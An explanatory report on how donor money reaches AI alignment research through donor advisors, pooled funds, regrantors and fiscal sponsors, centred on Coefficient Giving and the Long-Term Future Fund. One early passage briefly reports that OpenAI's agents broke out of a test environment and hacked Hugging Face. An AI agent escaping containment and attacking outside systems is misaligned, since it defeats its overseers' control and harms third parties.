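# How donor money reaches AI alignment work through funds, evaluators and advocates

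## Who funds AI alignment, and why donors let others choose

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to detect when they don't. Some alignment researchers work on interpretability, which means working out what a neural network is computing from its internal activity. Others build tests for deception, or work on AI control, meaning safeguards that hold even if a model actively tries to get around them. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, which also includes policy, security and the training of new researchers. Funders rarely separate alignment from the rest of AI safety in their accounts, so most published figures cover AI safety as a whole. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, start their history with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Eliezer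 Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 to hasten the arrival of AI more capable than people, and in 2005 it turned to the dangers of such AI. The field depended on donations from the start, and a small group of private donors funded this early work.

AI companies now run alignment teams, and several governments have set up AI safety institutes, so philanthropy pays for only part of the work. Philanthropy matters most where a company has little reason to pay, or where the work consists of checking the company. Cari Tuna, who with her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, is the field's largest donor, argues in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that the commercial incentives to make AI more capable are extremely strong and that nothing comparable pushes companies to deploy it safely. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that pioneered AI control, has done the work of checking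 a company. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators. Redwood depends on philanthropic money, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* (2026), and that grant came from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that this infrastructure "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". Berger has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also pointed out that the government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff.

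### The delegation problem

A philanthropic donor decides how much to give, where to direct it and often its exact use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philanthropy* (2024) quotes Aristotle's remark that anyone can give money away, but that choosing the recipient, amount, moment and purpose is hard. Most large alignment donors leave much of this choosing to an intermediary, a person or organisation that finds, judges or pays out grants on their behalf. Economists would call this a principal–agent problem, in which the principal (the donor) relies on an agent (the intermediary) who knows more and whose work the principal cannot fully check.

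Grantmakers rely on knowledge that is difficult to pick up quickly. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* is a career guide that draws on interviews with staff at Coefficient, which it discloses is also 80,000 Hours' main funder. It says grantmakers must decide whether a research idea makes sense, whether something like it has already failed, and whether the team can carry it out. Applicants may stretch the truth, so grantmakers also talk to applicants' former colleagues and neutral experts. Cost-effectiveness estimates are common in some other kinds of charity, but AI safety grantmakers rely more on rules of thumb, conversations with peers, the results of similar grants and gut feeling. Some opportunities never arrive as applications. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, should run a fellowship in practical policy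 skills. The institute had considered the idea before, and Hazell's advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead.

Choosing what to fund also takes time. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who funds the field, reports that a new programme, grantmaking.ai, offered $1 million in 2026 and funded 33 of 581 applications. At half an hour each, reading them all would take one person more than seven working weeks, not counting calls to referees. Slow decisions can also stop projects from starting. Catherine Brewer of Coefficient told 80,000 Hours about two researchers who were leaving a major AI lab and already had other job offers. Their new organisation would probably never have started if Coefficient had moved more slowly.

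Even very wealthy donors face these problems. Tuna and Moskovitz have given more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff. Tuna told Stanford PACS that when they began, most people advised them to focus on their passions, which didn't get them very far. So they worked with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to build a research and grantmaking team outside the foundation, and that team became Coefficient. Tuna finds that other donors are now reluctant to start from scratch too.

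Donors find it harder to tell whether an agent shares their aims than whether the agent is well informed. In many fields they can check results. Environmental donors, as Campos and Schiff point out, have figures for water quality or carbon emissions, but alignment donors are paying to prevent events that are rare or have never happened. If no catastrophe comes, nobody can say which grant helped. Funders therefore rely on indirect indicators, and their choice of indicators depends on how they expect AI to develop. When a grant disappoints, the donor has no good way to tell whether the agent was careless, unlucky or pursuing different aims.

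The best-known dispute of this kind concerns $30 million that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, gave to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI succeed and so sped up dangerous progress. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence over its approach to safety. Both camps want AI to be safe, so a donor who checked only that an intermediary shared that goal could hardly have predicted whether it would make this grant.

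Donors either trust the agent who chooses grants for them or keep some control over the money, and usually do some of each. Tuna, who cared most about global health, says she came to see AI as urgent partly by watching the technology and partly by trusting the colleagues closest to it. But Good Ventures has also stopped funding some of the areas its grantmakers had worked on. 80,000 Hours warns would-be grantmakers that funders may override them, and that funders typically know less about the field and care more about whether a grant excites them personally. A donor who can veto grants therefore brings that lack of information back into the decision, while a donor who defers to an agent is exposed to the agent's mistakes. Coefficient conceded in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that it had been slow to act on the rising value of technical safety research, and said it was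 glad that a smaller, independent fund had been paying for some of it in the meantime. Using more than one agent partly reduces this risk, though somebody still has to choose the agents.

### One gift of $100,000

Suppose a donor, a software engineer in the United States, wants to put $100,000 towards an alignment researcher's salary but doesn't know any alignment researchers. An advocate convinced her to give. Advocates are people or groups who persuade donors to fund alignment, or tell them which projects to support, without controlling any money.

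She pays the $100,000 into a donor-advised fund, a charitable account that gives her the tax deduction now and lets her recommend grants later. The IRS explains that the charity running the account, called the sponsoring organisation, then has legal control of the money, and the donor keeps only "advisory privileges" over where it goes.

A donor advisor now looks into the engineer's interests and suggests where to give, leaving the choice to her. Suppose the advisor knows of a promising researcher who works alone. Paying him directly from the account would make little sense, because the U.S. Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023) puts a 20% tax on any payment from such an account to an individual. The sponsoring organisation would owe that tax, $20,000 in this case, and managers who knowingly agreed to the payment would owe another 5%, or $5,000. Neither tax applies to a payment to an ordinary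 public charity. If the engineer recommended a grant that gave her or a related person more than an incidental benefit, there would be a tax of 125% of that benefit.

On the advisor's suggestion, she recommends that her $100,000 go to a pooled fund at a public charity. The fund combines it with other people's donations, and its managers decide where all of the money goes. The researcher applies to the fund. An evaluator reads his application, calls his references and proposes a grant of $100,000. A grantmaker, who has the authority to decide, approves it. In a small fund one person may do both jobs, but when two people do them, the grantmaker can ignore the evaluator's advice.

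The researcher has no charity of his own, and setting one up for a year's work would be slow and expensive. So the fund pays a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants for projects like his. The IRS requires the sponsor to have "complete discretion and control" over the funds, according to Propel Nonprofits' *Fiscal Sponsorship Guide for Hosts* (2024). Ashgro, a sponsor for AI safety projects, describes in its *FAQs* how it meets this requirement. The project legally becomes part of Ashgro, which employs the project's leader, does the accounts and handles tax compliance. People call the researcher the grantee, although the grant formally goes to his sponsor. He pays income tax on his salary.

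Each organisation that handles the money can charge a fee. Ashgro typically charges 5% to 10% of a project's revenue. Convergence Analysis, another sponsor, quotes about 7% of what the project spends in its *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*. At that rate, $100,000 would provide roughly $93,500 for the research and $6,500 for the sponsor. Convergence also wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, so this researcher would have to find a little more money first. Some grant programmes charge as well. Lightcone Commons, a platform that opened in 2026, adds 5% on top of each grant. If the pooled fund did the same, the original gift would cover a grant of about $95,200, and about $89,000 would be left after the sponsor's fee.

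Before the researcher is first paid, three charities have had legal control of the money: the one that runs the donor's account, the one behind the fund, and the fiscal sponsor. Any of them could have refused. The engineer could have bypassed the fund by recommending a payment directly to the fiscal sponsor for this researcher's project, but then she would have been choosing the grant herself, with whatever help the advisor gave her.

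### The main funders

Organisations often hold several of these roles at once, so the table below labels each by its main one. A regrantor is an individual who gets a budget and makes grants on their own judgement. In the S-process, several evaluators state how much they value each additional dollar to each applicant, funders state how much they trust each evaluator, and an algorithm computes the grants. The figures come from Manifund's bulletin, as updated on 1 November 2026, and many are best guesses from public information.

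| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Type of intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Grantmaking organisation and donor advisor |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | None: a foundation giving its own money |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Donor advisor, with some pooled funds |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Grantmaking organisation |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M | Pooled fund |
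| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35M | $64M | S-process |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | S-process, in a modified form |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M | Pooled fund |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M | Grantmaking organisation of one donor couple |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M | Training charity that also makes grants |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M | Grant programme of a donor's own foundation |
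| Manifund | $6M | $8M | Platform for regrantors and public proposals |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M | Pooled fund |

The columns add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, but these totals overstate the growth. Coefficient's $409 million for 2025 is the sum of two published grant lists, while its $1 billion for 2026 is an allocation to all catastrophic risks, including AI. Excluding Coefficient and the five funders with zero or no figure for 2025, the total for the remaining seven still rises from about $157 million to about $436 million.

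Several of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", its name for work on biological, cyber and model safety, but it had not published a list of recipients by November. The table's $40 million for the Tactical Opportunities Fund comes from private communications, while Manifund's grants database shows $25 million. Some funding is also undercounted, because Coefficient's public lists leave out some very large grants, including $160 million to an organisation called Resolution in July 2026.

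Some money appears in the table twice. Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants, so the same dollars can count as grants from both. The Tactical Opportunities Fund sends part of its money through Manifund ($1.75 million in 2025). The Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the totals much, and that seems right for the cases it names, because the BlueDot and Manifund rows together make up about 1% of the 2026 total.

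### How the funding grew

Tuna and Moskovitz started Good Ventures in 2011, and its partnership with GiveWell grew into Open Philanthropy, which began funding AI safety in 2015. Elon Musk gave $10 million to the new Future of Life Institute the same year. In 2016 Open Philanthropy set up a dedicated AI programme under Holden Karnofsky and soon became the field's main grantmaker. Donors together gave still only about $9 million in 2017, 80,000 Hours estimates. That year the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, opened the Long-Term Future Fund, which let smaller donors pool their money. SFF followed in 2019, funded by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, which ended the FTX Future Fund, a large new grantmaker. The release of ChatGPT that month brought the field far more public attention and turned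 much of its effort towards policy. Open Philanthropy's AI grants had reached a total of $330 million by 2023. It gave more than that in 2025 alone, and became Coefficient Giving at the end of that year. In 2026 Lightcone Commons launched in July, the Transformative AI Fund replaced the Long-Term Future Fund in August, and Anthropic had gone public by late November (Chen 2026, *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*). Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. In May, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together held about $370 billion for philanthropy, enough for some $37 billion a year across all causes if they spent a tenth of it annually.

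## Grantmaking organisations and donor advisors

A grantmaking organisation decides which projects receive a donor's money. A donor advisor does much of the same research, often with similar staff, but only recommends grants and leaves the decision to the donor. The distinction depends on who can still refuse a grant once the research is over. Coefficient Giving is difficult to classify because this varies by donor.

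### Who decides at Coefficient

Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, became an independent organisation in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017). Its staff worked mainly for Good Ventures, and Coefficient Giving's *Who We Are* still describes them as Good Ventures' "outsourced foundation staff". Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) explains why the organisation dropped the old name. Many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing, which was no longer quite true. The word "open" also no longer fit, because staff had once published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert but stopped as the organisation grew.

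Legally, Coefficient Giving pays few grants directly. Its *Grantmaking Process* explains that the company employing most of its staff sends a formal recommendation to another body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation or the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which does its own legal checks and then approves or refuses the grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that Coefficient's leaders had approved received funding, and in most of the exceptions the grantee had asked to cancel or postpone. In practice, Good Ventures has handed the choice of individual grants to Coefficient.

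However, the 99.5% counts only grants that Coefficient chose to put forward. Good Ventures declines to fund some kinds of work, so grants for that work may never reach the approval stage. Coefficient's staff choose grants within the limits the donors set. Tuna also chairs Coefficient, according to Stanford PACS.

For other donors, Coefficient often acts only as an advisor. Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios* mentions a private donor who picks AI safety grants one at a time from its suggestions. Such donors get recommendations monthly, quarterly or yearly, and can pay the grantees themselves or have Coefficient handle the contracts. The advice is free, according to Coefficient Giving's *Partner With Us*, but Coefficient looks for people who give more than $250,000 a year. By October 2025 it was advising over 20 individual donors on AI safety. Alexander Berger reports in Coefficient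 Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that, across all causes, it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, about a fifth of its total.

Donors can also let Coefficient Giving's grantmakers choose grants for them. When it changed its name, the organisation turned every programme into a fund that several donors can join (Coefficient Giving, 2025). This change may matter less in AI safety than it sounds, because only weeks earlier Coefficient had said that it usually advised AI donors on their independent giving instead of building central pooled funds. It reasoned that policy groups in particular benefit from having many different funders. An employee's research can therefore lead to a grant that Coefficient decides on or to a recommendation that a donor may decline.

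### From first conversation to renewal

Coefficient's staff find most grantees themselves. They also run open calls for proposals and recruit founders for organisations they think should exist. An investigator who likes a possible grantee after a first conversation writes a short note for senior colleagues, who decide whether the idea deserves a full investigation. Staff often skip this step for renewals and open-call applications. Some senior staff can recommend "discretionary" grants from a small budget without the usual approval. Under an earlier rule at Open Philanthropy, such grants could make up 10% of a programme officer's grantmaking.

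A typical investigation lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time. Complex or multi-year grants usually take four to six months, while an older version of Open Philanthropy's process page allowed six to nine months or more. The investigator asks what the applicant would do, why it would matter, what could go wrong, and how they would use grants of different sizes. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, investigators must disclose close relationships with people in their field and may have to step aside.

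The question about different sizes matters because Coefficient tries to judge marginal value, meaning the good done by the next dollar. In principle, an extra dollar should do about the same amount of good in each of its funds, and if it doesn't, Coefficient should move money to where it does more. Suppose the bar for funding is 10 units of good per $1 million, and a research group asks for $3 million. The first million would do 30 units of good, the second 15 and the third 6. The whole request averages 17 units per million, which is above the bar, but Coefficient should still stop at $2 million because the third million would do more good elsewhere.

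Nobody can put such numbers on alignment research, so Coefficient Giving relies partly on "stack ranking", or listing possible grants from best to worst. The bar is then the point on the list where the grantmakers stop funding. Berger also sees a weakness in thinking only about the next dollar. He writes that many of Coefficient Giving's best grants were far above the bar but became possible only after staff had recruited a founder or more or less set up the organisation. A grantmaker who only compared existing applications would have missed them.

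Once an investigator recommends a grant, managers and senior leaders often decide within a week or two. The paying body then does its checks. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for individuals and American nonprofits, 50 days for American universities and 76 days for universities abroad. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* sets out the usual conditions. Universities may add up to 10% of direct costs for overheads, and other organisations typically up to 15%. Grantees funded for a specific project must return any money they haven't spent or committed by the end date, unless they get an extension.

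Coefficient asks for few written reports and follows most grants through the investigator, who calls the grantee or sends a form every six months or so. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation requires reports on some grants, but Coefficient's staff usually don't see them and encourage grantees to spend as little time on them as possible. When a grant nears its end, staff investigate again, paying more attention to what the grantee has achieved.

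The $160 million grant to Resolution in July 2026 shows how much faster than usual Coefficient will now move. Resolution says that only six weeks passed between the first conversation and confirmation of the grant. Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving, wants to give more rigorous grounds for confidence that an AI system is aligned, by combining theory with careful experiments and having AI do part of the research. Coefficient committed $108 million as a base, and the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. A new organisation can't know how many good researchers will join, so the split lets Resolution plan for rapid growth without obliging Coefficient to pay for staff who are never hired.

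The base includes a small budget for regranting, so some of the money will pass through another intermediary before it reaches a researcher. Coefficient is Resolution's only funder for now. Resolution plans to look for others once it has results, but if Coefficient lost confidence before then, Resolution would have to replace all of its income.

### Larger grants and quicker decisions

Resolution's grant is slightly larger than the total of $157 million that Coefficient gave to technical AI safety in 2025, across more than 200 grants. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives totals for a wider portfolio of technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). Coefficient committed $168 million to this portfolio in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In September 2026 it was on track to commit over $1 billion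 for the year, including $352 million committed in August.

Coefficient's own posts describe the $1 billion as AI funding and count biosecurity separately, although Manifund describes it as an allocation to all catastrophic risks. The rise from $351 million to more than $1 billion therefore compares the same category of funding. The rise is in commitments, and the grantees will spend much of the money in later years. Besides Resolution's grant, Coefficient's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, about twice the grant that TNW reported. The three grants total almost $300 million, which could account for nearly half of the increase.

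Six months earlier, Berger had warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026, because helping new organisations start takes so much staff time. Coefficient got around this limit partly by making bigger grants. Most of the catastrophic-risk grants above $20 million that it has ever made were made in 2026. Even in its incomplete public lists, the average grant from its main AI fund rose from about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026.

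Coefficient also simplified approval, so a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician, 12 days after first speaking to him. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Faster approval helps people who would otherwise take another job, but it leaves fewer colleagues to catch an investigator's mistakes.

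On 9 September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched Project Tailwind, a call for people to found ambitious AI safety organisations. Coefficient's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes three sizes of grant. Pre-seed grants of $200,000 to $2 million let founders test an idea and build a team over 9 to 18 months. Seed grants of $2 million to $20 million pay for a launch and 18 to 36 months of growth. Scale grants start at $20 million and can exceed $200 million. Founders can apply for their next grant before the current one runs out.

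Coefficient Giving invites promising candidates to send a proposal and then pitch in a short meeting, though the strongest can go straight to the pitch. It doesn't expect to answer everyone, and software filters out proposals that have nothing to do with catastrophic AI risk or appear to be AI-written. It will consider nonprofits and public-benefit corporations, which are companies with a stated social purpose. When it invests in a company, it gives its shares to a malaria charity by default. Coefficient's *About Project Tailwind* also promises talent scouts and a bounty for anyone who refers a successful founder.

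### Is the field short of grantmakers?

In a hiring post of May 2026, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving argued that most of the money for AI safety is "bottlenecked on a tiny number of grant and investment advisors". Dozens of philanthropists hope to spend or invest tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance in the next several years, but very few people can find and check projects for them, or recruit founders where no project exists. Coefficient routinely hires fewer of these people than it planned to, and it had extended this round's deadline because too few had applied. Each new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually sit in an account for another year, and Muehlhauser thinks that AI may transform the world too soon for the field to waste a year.

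Muehlhauser's $30 million figure is plausible, although he was advertising jobs and had reason to make them sound important. Manifund counts 43 Coefficient staff on AI-focused teams, and $1 billion divided among them is about $23 million each. But the amount of money a grantmaker handles is a poor measure of the difference they make, since colleagues would have handled some of the best grants anyway.

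The difficulty of hiring also depends on the experience Coefficient Giving asks for and the salaries it offers. Julian Hazell had said that grantmakers needed to be fairly senior, with perhaps six years of work experience. Muehlhauser disagreed in part, pointing to colleagues who joined soon after university and moved a lot of money within 18 months. He added that Coefficient can take on only so many junior people before it needs more managers. Another commenter replied that the graduates Muehlhauser had in mind all went to Harvard or Oxford. Some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at an AI company. Coefficient doesn't intend to match that, though in March it was considering more competitive salaries.

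A commenter who sometimes serves as an evaluator for SFF, the fund that runs the S-process, doubted that the money had to go unspent. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including the AI evaluator METR and the training programme MATS. SFF hires evaluators like him for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to such groups. He argued that Coefficient could do the same if this works, and that SFF may be doing harm and should stop if the task is too hard for temporary staff.

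Muehlhauser answered that Coefficient can think highly of a group and still leave it short of money. The group may want a larger share of its funding to come from other donors, or the extra money may fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may also not have got round to it, because the group's needs have changed since its last grant or its renewal is waiting in a queue. Only these delays suggest a shortage of grantmakers, since more staff wouldn't bring in other donors or lift the group's next project above the bar. Someone else in the discussion suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which explanation applied to each applicant, which would need no new staff.

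Muehlhauser's other, stronger reply was that most of the new staff time on his team would go into working out what the field lacks and finding someone to build it. Coefficient Giving calls this "active grantmaking", as opposed to "passive grantmaking", which means assessing renewals and incoming applications. In an earlier hiring post, it said funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities they want to see. Its examples included software to stop thieves from copying an AI model and technology to verify international AI treaties.

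That sounds like a shortage of projects, or of people to found them, and some of Coefficient's other statements suggest the same. Project Tailwind's organisers call top talent the bottleneck. But according to the scaling post from the same month, Coefficient's main constraint is staff time. Both can be true if grantmakers find the founders. In that case, the scarce skill is closer to recruitment than to judging applications, and Coefficient is using scouts and referral bounties to try to get that skill without hiring more grantmakers.

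Technical safety offers a partial test. *New roles on my team*, an older Open Philanthropy hiring post, described the organisation's technical safety giving as far from where it should be. Peter Favaloro, who worked on those grants, blamed a lack of grantmakers, but added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund. In 2025, the team opened a call for proposals and changed its approval process. Coefficient Giving (2025) expected to spend about $40 million on the call over five months, with more available if the applications were good. Its technical safety giving rose from $46 million to $157 million that year.

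Many more projects were therefore worth funding than Favaloro's search had suggested, at least by the standards of 2025. But the result doesn't isolate the effect of grantmakers' time. Berger says that better AI models had by then made experimental safety research more productive, so the supply of good projects was probably growing too. For very small projects, the limit can be money. In the grantmaking.ai round, reviewers endorsed 91 applications, almost three times the number that received grants.

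Coefficient has had to choose between assessing applications and recruiting founders, and Muehlhauser says it closed one call for proposals to make time for recruiting. Suppose a grantmaker has 40 working weeks and takes two weeks to assess each application. The grantmaker could fund 20 good applications at $1 million each, for a total of $20 million. The same grantmaker could instead spend ten weeks on each of four new organisations and give each $1 million to start, for a total of only $4 million.

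Suppose that a year later all 20 ordinary grantees renew at the same size, while two of the four new organisations have closed and the other two can use $20 million each. Over two years, assessing applications has moved $40 million and recruiting founders $44 million. If only one new organisation had succeeded, recruiting would have moved just $24 million. The case for recruiting therefore depends on how often new organisations succeed and whether they have time to grow. Muehlhauser says that shorter AI timelines pushed Coefficient towards recruiting, because important gaps remained. But when timelines are short, having to wait for a new organisation to mature is also a bigger drawback.

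The evidence supports a narrower claim than the job advertisement makes. Coefficient seems short of people who can work out what is missing and persuade someone capable to build it, but there is much weaker evidence that the whole field lacks people who can judge ordinary applications.

### Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation

Other large intermediaries divide the decision differently. The table shows who chooses the grants and what size of donor each arrangement is for.

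| Arrangement | Who decides the grants | Size of donor | Open to applicants? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient, for Good Ventures | Coefficient, within Good Ventures' limits | One donor couple | Some calls, and Project Tailwind |
| Coefficient, advice | The donor | Over $250,000 a year | No separate route |
| Longview, advice | The donor | At least $1 million a year | Occasional calls |
| Longview, private funds | Longview | Over $100,000 | Occasional calls |
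| Macroscopic | Macroscopic | Not seeking donations | By email, but most get no reply |
| OpenAI Foundation | The foundation itself | No outside donors | No |

Longview Philanthropy is the closest to a pure donor advisor. Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded it in 2018. Its staff design giving strategies for wealthy donors, and most of the money it moves comes from donors acting on its recommendations. The money it directed to AI safety more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, when it directed over $75 million across all causes. Ten of its 37 staff work in its AI programme. Coefficient helped pay Longview's early running costs, but the two advise donors independently.

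Longview's private funds work more like a grantmaking organisation. The Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months. Longview sends its reports on these funds only to donors, which lets it back riskier or confidential projects but leaves outsiders with little to judge it by. One commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but expected Longview's fund for work on AI sentience to achieve much less. He conceded that he knew of no better grants that the sentience fund's manager was passing over. Longview is now closing its public alternative for small donors, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, about $690 each.

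Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit that began in 2019 as the Center for Emerging Risk Research, makes its own grant decisions and finds most grantees through its own research. Within AI safety it concentrates on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. Its grants run from $100,000 to $15 million. It expects to give up to $100 million in 2026 across all its work, including animal welfare, so its AI spending will probably be lower. It has recently tried a more open approach through a joint call with Astralis Foundation, whose *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) invites applications for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer. The two funders planned to give about $10 million, with an application that takes under an hour and a final decision within eight weeks.

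The OpenAI Foundation has no outside donor to satisfy, because its wealth is a large stake in OpenAI. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI resilience team, which had three publicly named members in November 2026. The foundation's commitments are growing much faster than that team. By late September it had announced $815 million across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to an Inside Philanthropy report cited by Manifund. The foundation was still looking for a programme officer for AI model safety.

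In July it hired Michael Belinsky, who had led the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. By November Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor or announced any grants from two calls for proposals with decisions due that summer. It is unclear whether his departure caused the delay.

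## Pooled funds and individual regrantors

Donors who give less than $100,000 a year are too small for most of the advisors, but they can use a pooled fund. The fund's managers choose grants for all the donations together, so a $100 donation funds the same grants as a $100,000 one, in proportion to its size. In regranting, a charity divides a pool of money into budgets for individual regrantors, who can each make grants without the others' agreement. Most regrantors do this part-time alongside research or other work in the field.

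### One shared decision or many separate ones

The two methods differ most in how many people must approve a project. Suppose a pooled fund has five managers, three of whom must agree to a grant, and each manager has a 30% chance of approving an unusual project. If they judge independently, the project gets funded about 16% of the time. If 13 regrantors with their own budgets consider the same project under the same assumptions, the chance that at least one approves it is about 99%.

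That helps both good and bad projects that most people would dismiss. If only one judge in ten would approve a harmful project, the five managers would fund it less than 1% of the time, while at least one of the 13 regrantors would fund it about 75% of the time. The real gap is smaller, because no regrantor sees every project and people in a small field tend to share opinions.

Someone other than the regrantor can usually still block a grant. Manifund, the platform that runs the best-known regranting programme in AI safety, reserves the right to veto any grant, though it promises to defer strongly to its regrantors. In a pooled fund, either the managers or the charity that houses the fund can refuse a grant. Donors can't block a grant in either case.

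When a grant goes wrong, a pooled fund's managers share the blame, and an unhappy donor can do little except stop giving. Manifund promotes regranting partly by saying that one person, rather than a committee, is responsible for each budget. That person risks their reputation and perhaps next year's budget, but usually not their own money.

Small donors can learn more from Manifund than from most pooled funds because it publishes the names of the regrantor and the recipient, the amount and the regrantor's reasons. Manifund's page for Apart Research, a group that trains new AI safety researchers, shows that Richard Ngo gave $100,000 because he thought hands-on experiments were probably the field's best form of outreach. Gavin Leech liked the group's results too, but gave $5,000. Because Manifund publishes these details, it has to send confidential projects to other funders. Pooled funds allow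 more exceptions to public reporting. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that two of the Long-Term Future Fund's 34 grantees from late 2021 asked the fund not to report on them publicly.

### The Long-Term Future Fund

For most of its life, the Long-Term Future Fund was the main place where a small donor could support AI safety and where a researcher without an employer could ask for money. From 2017 to 2026 it made more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million, an average of about $43,000. Its managers worked on it part-time and spent most of their hours on research or running other organisations.

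The fund grew quickly after 2020, when it spent $1.4 million. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) says the managers expected to be able to spend $3 million to $8 million that year. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues reported in *July 2021* that the managers didn't have that much, so they asked SFF for up to $1.5 million, and Jaan Tallinn gave them $675,000 through SFF. Even a fund for the public therefore relied partly on one of the field's largest donors. The managers also began considering applications all year instead of in rounds. In late 2021 they accepted 54% of the applications that passed a first screening.

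Through 2024 the fund gave away about $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. In 2025 it made only 20 grants, worth $1.2 million. The fund still had about $3.7 million when it closed in August 2026, roughly three times what it gave away in 2025, so a lack of donations can't fully explain the drop.

Caleb Parikh, head of the Long-Term Future Fund, gave his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund at EA Funds*, and noted that the other managers might not share all of them. When the fund began, few others made grants in AI safety, but several funders now make large numbers of grants for technical research, career changes and policy. The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for example, had just started Lightcone Commons.

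Parikh also doubts that the field's main problem is too few hours for judging applications. He partly disagrees with Luke Muehlhauser, who argues that a shortage of grantmakers is holding up most of the money. Parikh thinks the field more urgently needs people who notice and act on important ideas that others have missed. He thinks full-time grantmakers are badly placed to do this because they spend little time on research or on building organisations, and the fund had relied on part-timers for this reason. But he concedes that a fund making many small grants benefits from dedicated staff, who can work through applications and coordinate payments.

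His remaining reason was the legal constraints on the Centre for Effective Altruism, which housed the fund. Some of the grants Parikh liked most were awkward for a charity to make because they went to individuals or companies, or paid for work close to policy and advocacy. They took extra time and created legal or reputational risk for the Centre. Over time, Parikh found that he was ruling out some grants himself because of the Centre's constraints. A host charity can thus shape a fund's choices without formally refusing any grants. He thought the Centre's caution was reasonable but didn't want to keep working under it.

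The managers closed the fund rather than hand it to a new team under the old name. They thought its record reflected the judgement of particular people, and a new team would have inherited a reputation it hadn't earned. They set aside about $2.8 million for existing applicants, mostly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and about $0.9 million to start a successor.

Habryka and Parikh were both evaluators in that Lightcone Commons round, so Lightcone waived its 5% fee on the fund's contribution. The fee on $2 million would have been $100,000. One reader approved of the waiver but said the greater risk of bias was in who received the grants, since many applicants would be the managers' friends and former colleagues.

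### A successor with full-time staff

The Transformative AI Fund takes the opposite approach to staffing. EA Funds, the part of the Centre for Effective Altruism that runs its pooled funds, hired Lowe Lundin as full-time head and planned to give him a full-time colleague. EA Funds was following the example of its Animal Welfare Fund, which had raised much more money after its head went full-time. Lundin had previously led AI grantmaking at Astralis Foundation. Parikh stayed on as an advisor.

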